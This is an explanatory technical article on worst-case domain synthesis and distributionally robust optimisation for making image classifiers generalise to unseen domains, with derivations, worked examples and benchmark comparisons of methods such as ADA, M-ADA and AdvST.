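# Worst-case domain synthesis for domain generalisation: how adversarial distribution shifts are made and what they show about robustness

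## What is a worst-case domain, and why synthesise one?

Worst-case domain synthesis is a technique for training machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, to work on kinds of data absent from their training. An algorithm constructs artificial data on which the current model performs as badly as possible, the model is trained on that data, and the cycle repeats. Researchers hope that a model that can handle the hardest variation an algorithm can make will also handle the variation it encounters in use.

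When a classifier trained on photographs of seven kinds of thing, including horses, houses and guitars, is tested on sketches of the same seven, its accuracy may fall sharply, though people hardly notice the difference. Accuracy can also fall sharply between two collections of photographs. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier learned to recognise people in photographs from the Caltech101 dataset. It was right 99.6% of the time on Caltech101 and 11.8% of the time on another dataset, LabelMe.

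A *domain* is a joint distribution $P(x,y)$ of inputs and labels. For labelled images, it describes how often each image occurs with each label. Photographs form one domain and sketches another. A model learns from one or more *source domains* and is tested on a *target domain*. In *domain generalisation*, the developer has no target data during training. *Domain adaptation* is easier because the developer has target inputs without their labels, such as a set of unlabelled sketches.

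Often no data from the target domain are available before deployment. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, give the example of a robot's vision system. Every combination of robot, camera and surroundings makes a different target domain, and nobody can list them all in advance. They also work in the hardest version of the problem, *single-source domain generalisation*, where the training data come from only one domain. An algorithm trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons can look for patterns that hold in all three, but one trained only on photographs has no other domain to compare them with.

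### From the average to the worst case

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), picks the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the source data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $(x_i,y_i)$ is the $i$-th training image with its label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM is a respectable baseline, and researchers disagree about whether newer methods beat it. But very different classifiers can reach the same low loss on photographs. One might rely on the outline of a horse and another on brown hide against green grass, and only the outline survives in a sketch. The same problem limits the theoretical guarantee in *Rural Readiness* (2026), a study of learning with adversarially chosen domains. The guarantee compares a learned classifier with the worst of those that do well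 on every source domain, so it is meaningful only if all of those also do well on the target.

Worst-case training replaces the average over the source with a maximum over many domains:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

The goal is to find the parameters that minimise the highest expected loss across the domains in the set $\mathcal{U}$. This is called *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). The set $\mathcal{U}$ is the *ambiguity set*, and the domain with the highest expected loss for given parameters is the *worst-case domain*. The maximisation part of the procedure is called the adversary.

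The two rules can select different classifiers. Suppose classifier A has an average loss of 0.1 on photographs and 2.0 on line drawings, while classifier B has 0.2 and 0.6. ERM on photographs selects A. If the ambiguity set contains both domains, the minimax rule selects B because its highest loss is 0.6, compared with 2.0 for A, even though B does slightly worse on photographs.

DRO grew out of operations research. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), earlier robust methods guarded against the worst single outcome in a set, which could make decisions far too cautious, so researchers looked for the worst distribution over outcomes instead. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, writes domain generalisation as a problem of this kind, in which $\mathcal{U}$ holds every domain the model could meet, most of them unseen. Nobody can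 compute the maximum over $\mathcal{U}$, so every practical method replaces $\mathcal{U}$ with a smaller set that an algorithm can search. Much of the disagreement in this field is about which set to use.

Filling the set with the source domains and giving extra weight to whichever has the largest error helps little if all of them are unlike the target, and with a single source there is nothing to reweight. Reweighting individual images has the same limitation. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, point out that a common family of ambiguity sets, those based on $\phi$-divergences, admits only distributions that put their probability where the source already has some. A distribution in such a set can make photographs of horses at dusk more frequent, but it cannot include sketches if the source has none. New kinds of data therefore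 have to be synthesised.

### Three choices every method makes

An algorithm cannot search all possible domains, so its designer has to specify which quantities it may vary. The designer also has to choose a score for it to maximise and, since no human will label the resulting examples, justify the labels they carry.

Methods differ in what they search over to find a worst-case domain. Volpi and colleagues adjust the pixels of each training image and measure the size of the shift by the change in the network's internal features. Kim, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation*, use an image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns. The amplitude spectrum gives the strength of each pattern, and the phase spectrum gives its alignment. Their adversary is a small network that generates amplitude spectra. Wen and Yang search over the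 parameters of an image generator. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) lists further options, including perturbed features and standard image transformations with learnable settings.

The obvious score to maximise is the current model's loss, as Volpi and colleagues and Wen and Yang do. Kim and colleagues start from *classifier discrepancy*, the share of inputs on which two classifiers predict different labels. They look for a domain on which classifiers that all fit the source data disagree as much as possible. Unlike the loss, this disagreement can be measured without labels.

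Maximising the loss without constraints can make labels wrong. For example, an easy way to raise the loss on a picture of a horse is to turn it into a picture of a guitar while keeping the label "horse". Volpi and colleagues put an infinite penalty on changing a label, so every synthetic image keeps the label of its original. They also penalise movement in feature space so that the image still matches that label. Only the second penalty keeps the labels valid, and it relies on the assumption that images with nearby features have similar content.

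Kim and colleagues keep the phase spectrum of the source image because phase is widely thought to carry the content and amplitude the style. They also require the generated images to remain distinguishable by class. Keeping the phase doesn't guarantee this, since a horse image with zero amplitude everywhere would be blank but still have its label. To avoid such images, they blend each generated amplitude spectrum with the original. Wen and Yang bound the generator's reconstruction error, which ties the generated distribution as a whole to the training data but protects individual images less.

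The choices are not fully independent. When Kim and colleagues replaced their amplitude generator with one that produced whole images pixel by pixel, average accuracy on their photo-to-sketch benchmark fell from 89.3% to 87.95%. The pixel version had no source phase and therefore no labels, so they trained it on disagreement alone. Their amplitude version got the same score when they trained it without labels in the same way. This suggests that the Fourier search space improved accuracy by providing usable labels rather than better images.

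### How it differs from related techniques

Random augmentation also alters training images by flipping them, shifting their colours or, in a method called RandConv, passing them through a filter with random weights. These changes cover a range of shifts, but they are chosen without regard to which ones cause the current model to make errors. If one colour change in a thousand makes the classifier fail, random sampling will produce it about once in a thousand draws, while an adversary searches for it directly. Zhou and colleagues note that gradient-based methods often double the computation. Random changes add so little that the standard ERM baseline already includes them.

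The minimax formula is also used in defences against *adversarial examples*, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. The ambiguity set for these defences contains only tiny changes to each image, while worst-case domain synthesis aims for changes as large and visible as the step from photograph to sketch. Gradient-based methods may fall short of this aim. Zhou and colleagues report a frequent criticism that the perturbations these methods produce look more like faint noise than a real change of domain, and *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) likewise objects that the changes are often merely local.

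Domain-adversarial training has a confusingly similar name, but it doesn't create a new domain. It trains a second classifier to identify an image's source domain from the model's features, while the model learns features that make this difficult. The method needs at least two sources with domain labels, so it can't be used if all the training images are photographs. One variant does perturb the images to confuse the domain classifier. Kim and colleagues argue that confusing the object classifier, the one that recognises horses and guitars, gives examples that are much harder in the way that matters.

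### How large should the ambiguity set be?

At one extreme, the set contains only the source domain, and the minimax objective reduces to minimising the average loss on photographs. At the other, it contains every possible pairing of images and labels, including horses labelled as guitars. The best a classifier can do then, under the usual logarithmic loss, is to give each of the seven classes a probability of one seventh for every image, which makes its loss the same on every domain but its predictions useless.

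Useful sets lie between these extremes. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*, describe this trade-off throughout DRO, where sets that are too large give over-cautious solutions and sets that are too small fail to protect. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) separates the two effects. Once the set is wide enough to contain the true target, the error from missing it disappears, but the harm from caution keeps growing with the size of the set and eventually dominates.

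In much of DRO, the data help to determine how large the set of distributions should be. The unknown distribution is the one that produced the sample, and there are guarantees that a large enough set contains it if the set is built on the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving its probability mass. Domain generalisation lacks these guarantees because the target distribution did not produce the training data, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. Volpi and colleagues say that the right size is unknown in advance and that cross-validation cannot properly settle it. Their results also show that preparing for distant domains can reduce accuracy on a close one. They trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and did better than ERM on three quite different digit datasets, but accuracy fell on USPS,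 which closely resembles MNIST.

The set's shape matters as well as its size, because a set can leave out useful styles while including implausible ones. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that existing adversarial augmentation cannot reach styles far from the source. Enlarging the set to include those styles may also let in many implausible distributions, a problem that *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) attributes to poorly chosen distance measures, which force a larger radius. A set that extends towards sketches and cartoons, but hardly at all towards garbled photographs, would be more useful than a larger ball. This is the main reason for searching in Fourier spectra or through image generators.

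### The benchmark datasets

Five image collections recur in this literature. Researchers usually hold out one domain, train on the others, test on the one held out, and repeat this for each domain. The accuracies below are ERM's lowest on any held-out domain in each collection, as reported in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020).

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | ERM on its hardest domain |
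|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | Cartoons, 77.9% |
| VLCS | Photographs from four older datasets | 5 | 10,729 | LabelMe, 63.3% |
| OfficeHome | Everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs | 65 | 15,588 | Clip art, 53.4% |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals, from camera traps at four locations | 10 | 24,788 | Location L46, 37.6% |
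| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real images, sketches | 345 | 586,575 | Quick drawings, 12.8% |

The running example comes from PACS, which has 1,670 photographs and 3,929 sketches by the count in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026). ERM reached 79.1% on sketches when trained on photographs, art and cartoons. It reached 97.8% on photographs when those were held out instead, so the direction of the shift matters a good deal.

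The five also differ in what changes between domains. In PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, it is mostly the style of the picture. In VLCS, it is scenery and viewpoint, and *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes those shifts as subtle and close to real life. In TerraIncognita, it is the location of the camera. An adversary that alters colours and textures can plausibly imitate the change from photograph to cartoon, but it cannot show an animal from a new angle.

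## How is the hardest nearby domain computed?

Infinitely many distributions lie near any source distribution, but Volpi and colleagues showed how to approximate the worst one by altering the training images one at a time. Later papers call this method *adversarial data augmentation* (ADA), and most methods that build on it keep its structure and fix one part.

### Measuring the distance between domains

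ADA starts from the minimax objective and takes a ball around the source distribution $P_0$ as the ambiguity set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P:\,D_\theta(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

The radius $\rho$ limits how far the adversary's distribution can be from the source. The distance $D_\theta$ is a Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. Mass can move to where the source has none, so the ball includes distributions with images that never occur in the source, such as coloured digits when the source has only grey ones.

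What counts as a small change depends on the cost of moving one unit of mass from one labelled image to another. Volpi and colleagues calculate it from the network's last hidden layer, the list of numbers $z$ from which the final layer works out the class scores:

$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\lVert z-z'\rVert_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}$ is one if the labels differ and zero otherwise, so changing a label has infinite cost. Changing pixels can have a low cost, even when the change is large. For example, photographs of a horse at noon and at dusk may differ in almost every pixel, but if the network has learned to ignore the light, their features are close and the cost is low.

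Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, had earlier used this framework with distance measured between inputs, which suited their aim of defending against changes too small to see. When Volpi and colleagues compared the two distances on digits, measuring between features gave better accuracy on unseen domains. The weakness of feature distance is that the features come from the network being trained. If that network confuses two shapes, it also gives them similar features, so turning one into the other counts as a small change.

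### From a search over distributions to a search per image

The supremum over the ball is still intractable, so ADA replaces the fixed limit on distance with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance:

$$\sup_{P}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]-\gamma D_\theta(P,P_0)\big\}$$

A high price keeps the worst-case domain close to the source, and a low price lets it move away. This form, a *Lagrangian relaxation*, has a convenient dual. It equals the average, over the source data, of a quantity that depends on one example at a time:

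$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y_0))=\sup_{x}\ \big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-\gamma\,c_\theta\big((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0)\big)\big\}$$

The function $\phi_\gamma$ is the *robust surrogate loss*. The equality holds because both the expected loss and the transport cost are averages over units of mass. Moving one image does not affect the loss or transport cost of another, so the adversary can choose the worst destination for each image separately. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes the result as a transport map, and the worst-case domain is the distribution of the source examples after the map has moved them.

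With a ball, by contrast, the images do compete, since they share one budget $\rho$. Sinha and colleagues give the dual for that case too:

$$\sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]\big\}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the trade-off between raising the loss and moving the images, so the budget goes to the images where it raises the loss most. ADA fixes $\gamma$, which then determines the radius.

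Under suitable conditions, the gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ with respect to the network's parameters is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst image $x^\star$, so once the algorithm has $x^\star$, it can train on it like any other image. Finding $x^\star$ is harder. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit. They also show that if the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ exceeds a bound on its curvature, the inner problem has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly. But a large $\gamma$ keeps the shift small, so this guarantee is strongest for small shifts, while domain generalisation needs it more for large ones.

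### A one-dimensional case

Suppose that $z$ is a single number and that the loss near $z_0$ is a straight line with slope $g$. A move of length $d$ raises the loss by $gd$ and costs $\gamma d^2/2$. The difference, $gd-\gamma d^2/2$, is largest at $d=g/\gamma$, where it equals $g^2/(2\gamma)$. For a slope of 2:

| Price $\gamma$ | Move $g/\gamma$ | Rise in loss | Transport penalty | Net gain $g^2/(2\gamma)$ |
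|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Cutting the penalty weight to a quarter makes both the move and the net gain four times as large. Doubling the slope at the same penalty weight doubles the move, so the adversary moves images furthest when the model is already fragile on them.

The example also reveals an error in the theory. For the general case, Volpi and colleagues print the expansion $\phi_\gamma\approx\ell+\frac{1}{\gamma}\lVert\nabla_z\ell\rVert_2^2$, whose second term is twice the gain in the table. Their appendix derives upper and lower bounds of $\frac{1}{2(\gamma-L)}$ and $\frac{1}{2(\gamma+L)}$ on the coefficient, where $L$ limits how fast the slope changes, but the stated results omit the 2. The printed upper bound is still true, though looser than necessary, but the lower bound is false because it would require a gain of at least 1 in the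 first row of the table. The training algorithm never uses the constant, so the error doesn't affect the experiments.

Real losses also curve, and when the second derivative $h$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the best move becomes $g/(\gamma-h)$. With $\gamma=4$ and $h=2$, the move is 1 instead of 0.5, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ falls towards $h$. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an exact formula for linear regression with squared loss and a squared-distance penalty. The adversary multiplies the loss on each example by $\gamma/(\gamma-\lVert\theta\rVert^2)$. If $\lVert\theta\rVert^2=1$, that factor is 2 at $\gamma=2$, 11 at $\gamma=1.1$, and infinite below 1. In classification, the best move stays finite because the slope of the usual softmax loss in feature space has an upper limit.

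### Two interpretations of the perturbation

In many dimensions, the move $g/(\gamma-h)$ becomes $(\gamma I-H)^{-1}\nabla_z\ell$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This is a *Tikhonov-regularised Newton step*. Newton's method uses the slope and curvature at one point to step towards an optimum, and the added term $\gamma I$ shortens the step. The features of a synthetic image are therefore, to a good approximation, those of the original moved one short Newton step in a direction that increases the loss.

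The surrogate loss also resembles a form of regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty that discourages extreme parameters. For a softmax classifier, and with the constant corrected,

$$\phi_\gamma\approx\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big\lVert\theta_{c,y}-\sum_j p_j\,\theta_{c,j}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\theta_{c,j}$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $j$ and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives that class. Ridge regularisation pulls all weights towards zero, whatever the data. This penalty pulls the probability-weighted average of the class vectors towards the vector of the correct class. Take two classes with one-dimensional weights 1 and −1, and $\gamma=10$. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.002. At a probability of 0.5, the average is 0 and the penalty is 0.05, or 25 times as much. Confident, correct predictions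 cost almost nothing.

Both results assume that $\gamma$ is large compared with the curvature and that some image exists for every possible feature vector. They describe small steps accurately but give little reason to expect that a model trained on handwritten digits will classify house numbers well.

### The training loop

In the digit experiments, the algorithm ran as follows:

1. Train the network for 100 small batches on the current dataset.
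2. Copy images from the dataset and change their pixels by 15 steps of gradient ascent on $\ell-\gamma c_\theta$, keeping the labels.
3. Add the altered copies to the dataset.
4. Repeat these steps $K$ times, then train on everything that has accumulated.

Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds have already altered. In each round, the algorithm penalises only the distance from that round's starting image, so a synthetic image can end up further from its original than a single search would allow. The original images stay in the dataset throughout.

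### What it did for digits

Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-rendered digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from the mail). The table shows their results with $\gamma=1$ and four rounds.

| Test domain | ERM | ADA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
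| SVHN | 28.3% | 33.5% | +5.2 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 58.4% | +3.6 |
| SYN | 40.6% | 44.1% | +3.5 |
| USPS | 78.9% | 76.8% | −2.1 |

The number of rounds affects accuracy more than the penalty $\gamma$ does. With a single round at $\gamma=1$, accuracy on SVHN was 28.4%, practically the same as ERM. With four rounds, it stayed between 30.4% and 34.6% as $\gamma$ ranged from one millionth to ten thousand, and individual settings varied by about three points between runs. In the one-dimensional theory, that range of $\gamma$ would change the size of the move by a factor of ten billion. Accuracy probably varied so little because the algorithm doesn't reach the maximum in its objective. Fifteen steps of fixed size can stop well short of it when $\gamma$ is small and overshoot it when $\gamma$ is large. If so, the number of steps and rounds determines the size of the shift, and the ambiguity set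 in the equations is only loosely related to the one the network is trained on.

On USPS, all 44 combinations of penalty and number of rounds scored below ERM, though often by less than the variation between runs. The original paper attributes this to worst-case training leaving the region close to MNIST unexplored. Later repetitions found neither a clear loss nor a real gain on USPS.

Nobody can pick $\gamma$ without target data, so they also trained seven models with different values and used the most confident one to classify each test image. This raised accuracy further on the three distant datasets. They also compared single models with ADDA, a domain-adaptation method. ADDA was clearly more accurate on USPS and slightly more accurate on MNIST-M, but ADA was more accurate on SYN, even though it was not trained on any SYN images.

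### Street scenes

The other test used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-rendered street scenes in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, averaged over classes. Each model was trained on 900 images of one place in one condition, such as a highway at night, and tested on two other places in five conditions.

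Volpi and colleagues emphasise the gains from training on night scenes. The average score over the ten test sets rose from 13.1 to 21.8 for the model trained on the highway at night, and from 18.7 to 22.2 for the model trained on a New York-like city at night. They suggest that an ordinary model trained at night becomes strongly biased towards dark scenes and that the adversary breaks this bias. Training on dawn images also gave consistent gains, and the five highway models improved on every test set. The model trained on the city in spring was an exception. It got worse on nine of the ten test sets, and its average fell from 20.2 to 17.9.

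These gains also depend on the baseline. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020) repeated part of the experiment with much better ordinary models. For the highway in spring, ERM averaged 35.0, compared with 16.0 in the original, and ADA's improvement shrank from 7.3 points to 1.8.

### Pushing the domains further out

Qiao and colleagues wanted to fix a conflict built into ADA. The adversary should create domains very unlike the source, but the feature penalty holds every image near its original. Their method, M-ADA, adds an incentive to leave. It uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on MNIST reconstructs other kinds of image badly, so a large reconstruction error is a sign that an image lies outside the source. The adversary maximises

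$$\ell(\theta;x^{+})-\alpha\cdot\text{feature distance}+\beta\cdot\text{reconstruction error}$$

and so looks for images that are far from the source as pictures but near it in features. The term raised the Wasserstein distance between the source and the synthetic domains from 0.032 to 0.078.

M-ADA also replaces ADA's set of seven models with a single network. It trains this network with a form of *meta-learning*, in which learning on the source domain, MNIST, should also help with the synthetic digits. The algorithm takes a trial gradient step on the source, measures the resulting network's loss on every synthetic domain, and then updates the original parameters to reduce the source loss and these losses together. The single network has 4.5 million parameters, compared with 31.9 million for the set, and takes 3 milliseconds per prediction instead of 22.

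Average accuracy on the four digit datasets was 49.3% for ERM, 54.6% for ADA and 59.5% for M-ADA. M-ADA's accuracy fell to 55.4% without the autoencoder term and to 58.6% without meta-learning, so most of its gain over ADA came from the greater distance that the autoencoder term produces. Removing the feature penalty, the only term that ties an image to its label, lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, so this safeguard seems to matter little for simple digits and a few steps of ascent. Greater distance helped only up to a point, since accuracy fell when Qiao and colleagues used more than three synthetic domains or gave the autoencoder term too much weight.

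*Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with M-ADA, offers a different remedy for the small shifts. It adds the entropy of the model's prediction to the adversary's score. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. With two classes, an image on which the model gives the correct class a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 but an entropy of only 0.06. At 50%, both are 0.69. The digit experiments give entropy a weight of 10, so the evenly balanced image now counts as harder, scoring 7.6 against 5.2 for the confidently misclassified one, before any transport cost.

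Zhao and colleagues derive the term from information theory, but the derivation is loose. It treats the network as deterministic, which makes the entropy of its prediction for a given image zero, and then maximises the average of that same entropy. Seeking images the network is uncertain about doesn't depend on this derivation, and it mostly raised accuracy in their experiments. Compared with ADA, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.0% on SVHN, from 58.7% to 64.0% on MNIST-M, and from 75.1% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial blur, noise and weather. It fell slightly on USPS, from 80.4% to 79.1%.

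In that last result, the improvement was greatest for noise and glass blur, while accuracy fell slightly for fog, brightness and contrast. The perturbations mainly prepared the network for disturbances in fine detail, but a style change, such as from photograph to cartoon, also alters large areas of colour.

### Searching over transformations instead of pixels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values, and almost every way of changing them looks like noise. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) restricts the adversary to changes already used to augment images, such as rotation, translation and shifts of hue or brightness. It chains up to three of twelve standard operations and finds their settings by gradient ascent. For a change of brightness followed by a change of hue, the search covers only a few numbers.

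The same mathematics applies when the ambiguity set contains only domains that these operations can produce from the source. The feature distance and the infinite penalty for changing a label stay the same. The dual becomes an average, over transformations and source images, of the worst result that each transformation can give for each image. Here too, the infinite penalty keeps the label fixed but does not ensure that it still fits the image, since a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

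AdvST reached 80.1% accuracy on the digits. When it was trained on PACS photographs and tested on the other three PACS domains, it averaged 64.1%, compared with 37.8% for ADA. On sketches alone, it scored 67.7% and ADA scored 30.1%. In an ablation on digits, replacing pixel changes with transformations raised accuracy from 59.3% to 77.0%, and adding two training terms raised it to 80.0%.

Part of this comes from knowledge the designers supplied. An adversary that changes pixels has to find changes that preserve the label, such as recolouring a horse, whereas AdvST starts with a list of changes that usually preserve it. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of that list from the effect of searching for the worst settings. The closest comparison available is RandAugment, which applies standard operations at random. It scored 66.4% on the digits and 44.6% on PACS, well above ADA and well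 below AdvST, but it uses a different list of operations.

### Changing the optimiser

*Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) keeps the adversary unchanged and changes how the network learns from it. The paper argues that adversarial training explores too small a region of parameter space. It guides the optimisation with the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which a tiny difference between two copies of the network grows or shrinks during training. In one dimension, a step with learning rate $\eta$ on a loss of curvature $h$ multiplies the difference by $1-\eta h$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $h=5$, the difference halves at every step and the exponent is $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$.

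The target is an exponent just below zero, at what physicists call the edge of chaos. Whenever the exponent rises, the optimiser lowers the learning rate so that training stays in that region longer. But the exponent approaches zero under any schedule that shrinks the learning rate, so the edge-of-chaos explanation is hard to distinguish from one based on ordinary learning-rate decay.

Adding the method to AdvST raised average accuracy on PACS from 67.1% to 69.5%, with each domain serving as the source in turn. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 54.4% on OfficeHome and from 27.2% to 28.2% on DomainNet. (Averaging the individual scores gives slightly higher results for the combination than the reported means, at 69.8%, 54.7% and 28.8%.) The gain was largest with little training data. When trained on a tenth of PACS, the combination reached 58.7%, compared with 49.3% for AdvST alone. Adding the method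 to ADA raised accuracy on PACS by only half a percentage point.

Other work confirms that the choice of optimiser can matter as much as the synthetic data. In *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), networks trained on one PACS domain without an adversary averaged 49.5% with stochastic gradient descent, 64.3% with Adam and 69.5% with the paper's own optimiser. In the Lyapunov experiments, by contrast, plain gradient descent did slightly better than Adam.

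### Where these methods stand

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, which proposes BiSDG, has the most recent broad comparison. The table adds the Lyapunov results to that comparison and takes the ERM baseline on DomainNet from the Lyapunov paper. The training domain is MNIST for Digits, photographs for PACS and real images for DomainNet. Each number is the average over the benchmark's other domains.

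| Method | What it changes | Digits | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 49.3% | – | 23.8% |
| ADA | Pixels, by loss | 54.6% | 37.8% | 24.3% |
| Maximum entropy | Pixels, by loss and uncertainty | 59.3% | 39.6% | 24.7% |
| M-ADA | Pixels, with an incentive to leave the source | 59.5% | – | – |
| RandAugment | Standard operations, at random | 66.4% | 44.6% | 26.3% |
| AdvST | Standard operations, by loss | 80.1% | 64.1% | 27.1% |
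| AdvST, Lyapunov-guided | The same, with a new learning-rate rule | – | 65.1% | 28.2% |
| BiSDG | Fixed groups of operations | 82.7% | 65.3% | 28.3% |

In every column, random operations beat the adversaries that work on pixels. BiSDG applies five fixed groups of operations, such as colour shifts or geometric distortions, instead of searching for a worst-case domain. It also trains a small extra network to adjust the features to each group. It uses an adversary only in an extra training term, which teaches the model to resist the small change to each image that alters the prediction most. Without this term, accuracy on the digits drops from 82.7% to 79.2%, close to AdvST's. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) also builds on random augmentation, and tries to stop the network from forgetting earlier augmentations as it learns new ones.

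The PACS column needs particular caution. The Lyapunov paper reports 52.4% for ADA trained on photographs in one table and 40.7% in another, while the comparison above has 37.8%. AdvST's lead over ADA is therefore 26 points by one set of published figures and 10 by another. The figures for DomainNet, which has far more classes and images, vary less and show smaller gains. ADA improved on ERM there by half a point, and the best method in the table improved on ERM by four and a half points.

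## Why does disagreement between classifiers signal a hard domain?

The idea of measuring difficulty by classifier disagreement comes from domain adaptation, where the target images have no labels. It is based on a theorem about how much a classifier's error can rise from one domain to another.

### The bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem for two classes, but the argument works for any number. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers under consideration. Write $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ for a classifier's error rates on the source and the target, and $d_S(h,h')$ and $d_T(h,h')$ for the share of images on which two classifiers differ. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

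$$e_T(h)\ \le\ e_S(h)+\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}}\big|d_S(h_1,h_2)-d_T(h_1,h_2)\big|+\lambda$$

Ordinary training reduces the source error $e_S(h)$. The supremum is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers, between a pair's rates of disagreement on the source and on the target. The *joint error* $\lambda$ is the lowest value of $e_S(h)+e_T(h)$ that any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. If $\mathcal{H}$ contained only classifiers that judge by colour, none would do well on both photographs and pencil sketches, so the joint error would be large and training on more photographs would not reduce it.

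The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $e_T(h)\le e_T(h^*)+d_T(h,h^*)$. Their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus the largest gap. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $d_S(h,h^*)\le e_S(h)+e_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With a source error of 2%, a largest gap of 30% and a joint error of 5%, the target error is at most 37%.

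### What remains when the classifiers fit the source

Suppose that $\mathcal{H}_S$ contains only classifiers that are wrong on at most 1% of the source images. Two of them can differ on at most 2% of those images. As the permitted error shrinks to zero, so do the source error and the disagreement on the source, and the gap reduces to the disagreement on the target:

$$\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}_S} d_T(h_1,h_2)$$

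This is the *maximum classifier discrepancy* (MCD). The bound still includes the joint error $\lambda$, and the restriction can make it larger. The proof requires $h^*$ to belong to the restricted set, so $\lambda$ becomes the lowest target error among classifiers that fit the source. Classifiers in a smaller set can disagree less, but the set is also less likely to contain one that works on the target.

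### Ten sketches

If two classifiers are perfect on the source photographs but disagree on 4 of 10 sketches, at least one of them is wrong on each of those four. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 40%, so at least one classifier is wrong on 20% or more of the sketches. Their actual error rates may be much higher, because both could also be wrong on the six sketches where they agree.

This reasoning doesn't involve the joint error, which matters only for the upper limit. If $D$ is the maximum discrepancy among classifiers that are perfect on the source, and $\lambda_S$ is the lowest target error among them, then

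$$\frac{D}{2}\ \le\ \max_{h\in\mathcal{H}_S} e_T(h)\ \le\ D+\lambda_S$$

With $D=40\%$ and $\lambda_S=5\%$, the worst of these classifiers has an error between 20% and 45%. An adversary that increases $D$ therefore always raises the lower limit, but training that reduces $D$ lowers the upper limit only if the joint error stays small.

Now suppose the ten images show brown houses on green lawns, and both classifiers have learned that brown on green means "horse". They agree on every image and are always wrong, so their discrepancy is zero and their error is 100%. If every classifier that fits the source makes this mistake, the joint error is 100% and the bound is true but useless. If some other classifier judges by outline and gets the houses right, the maximum discrepancy is 100%, but comparing A and B doesn't reveal it.

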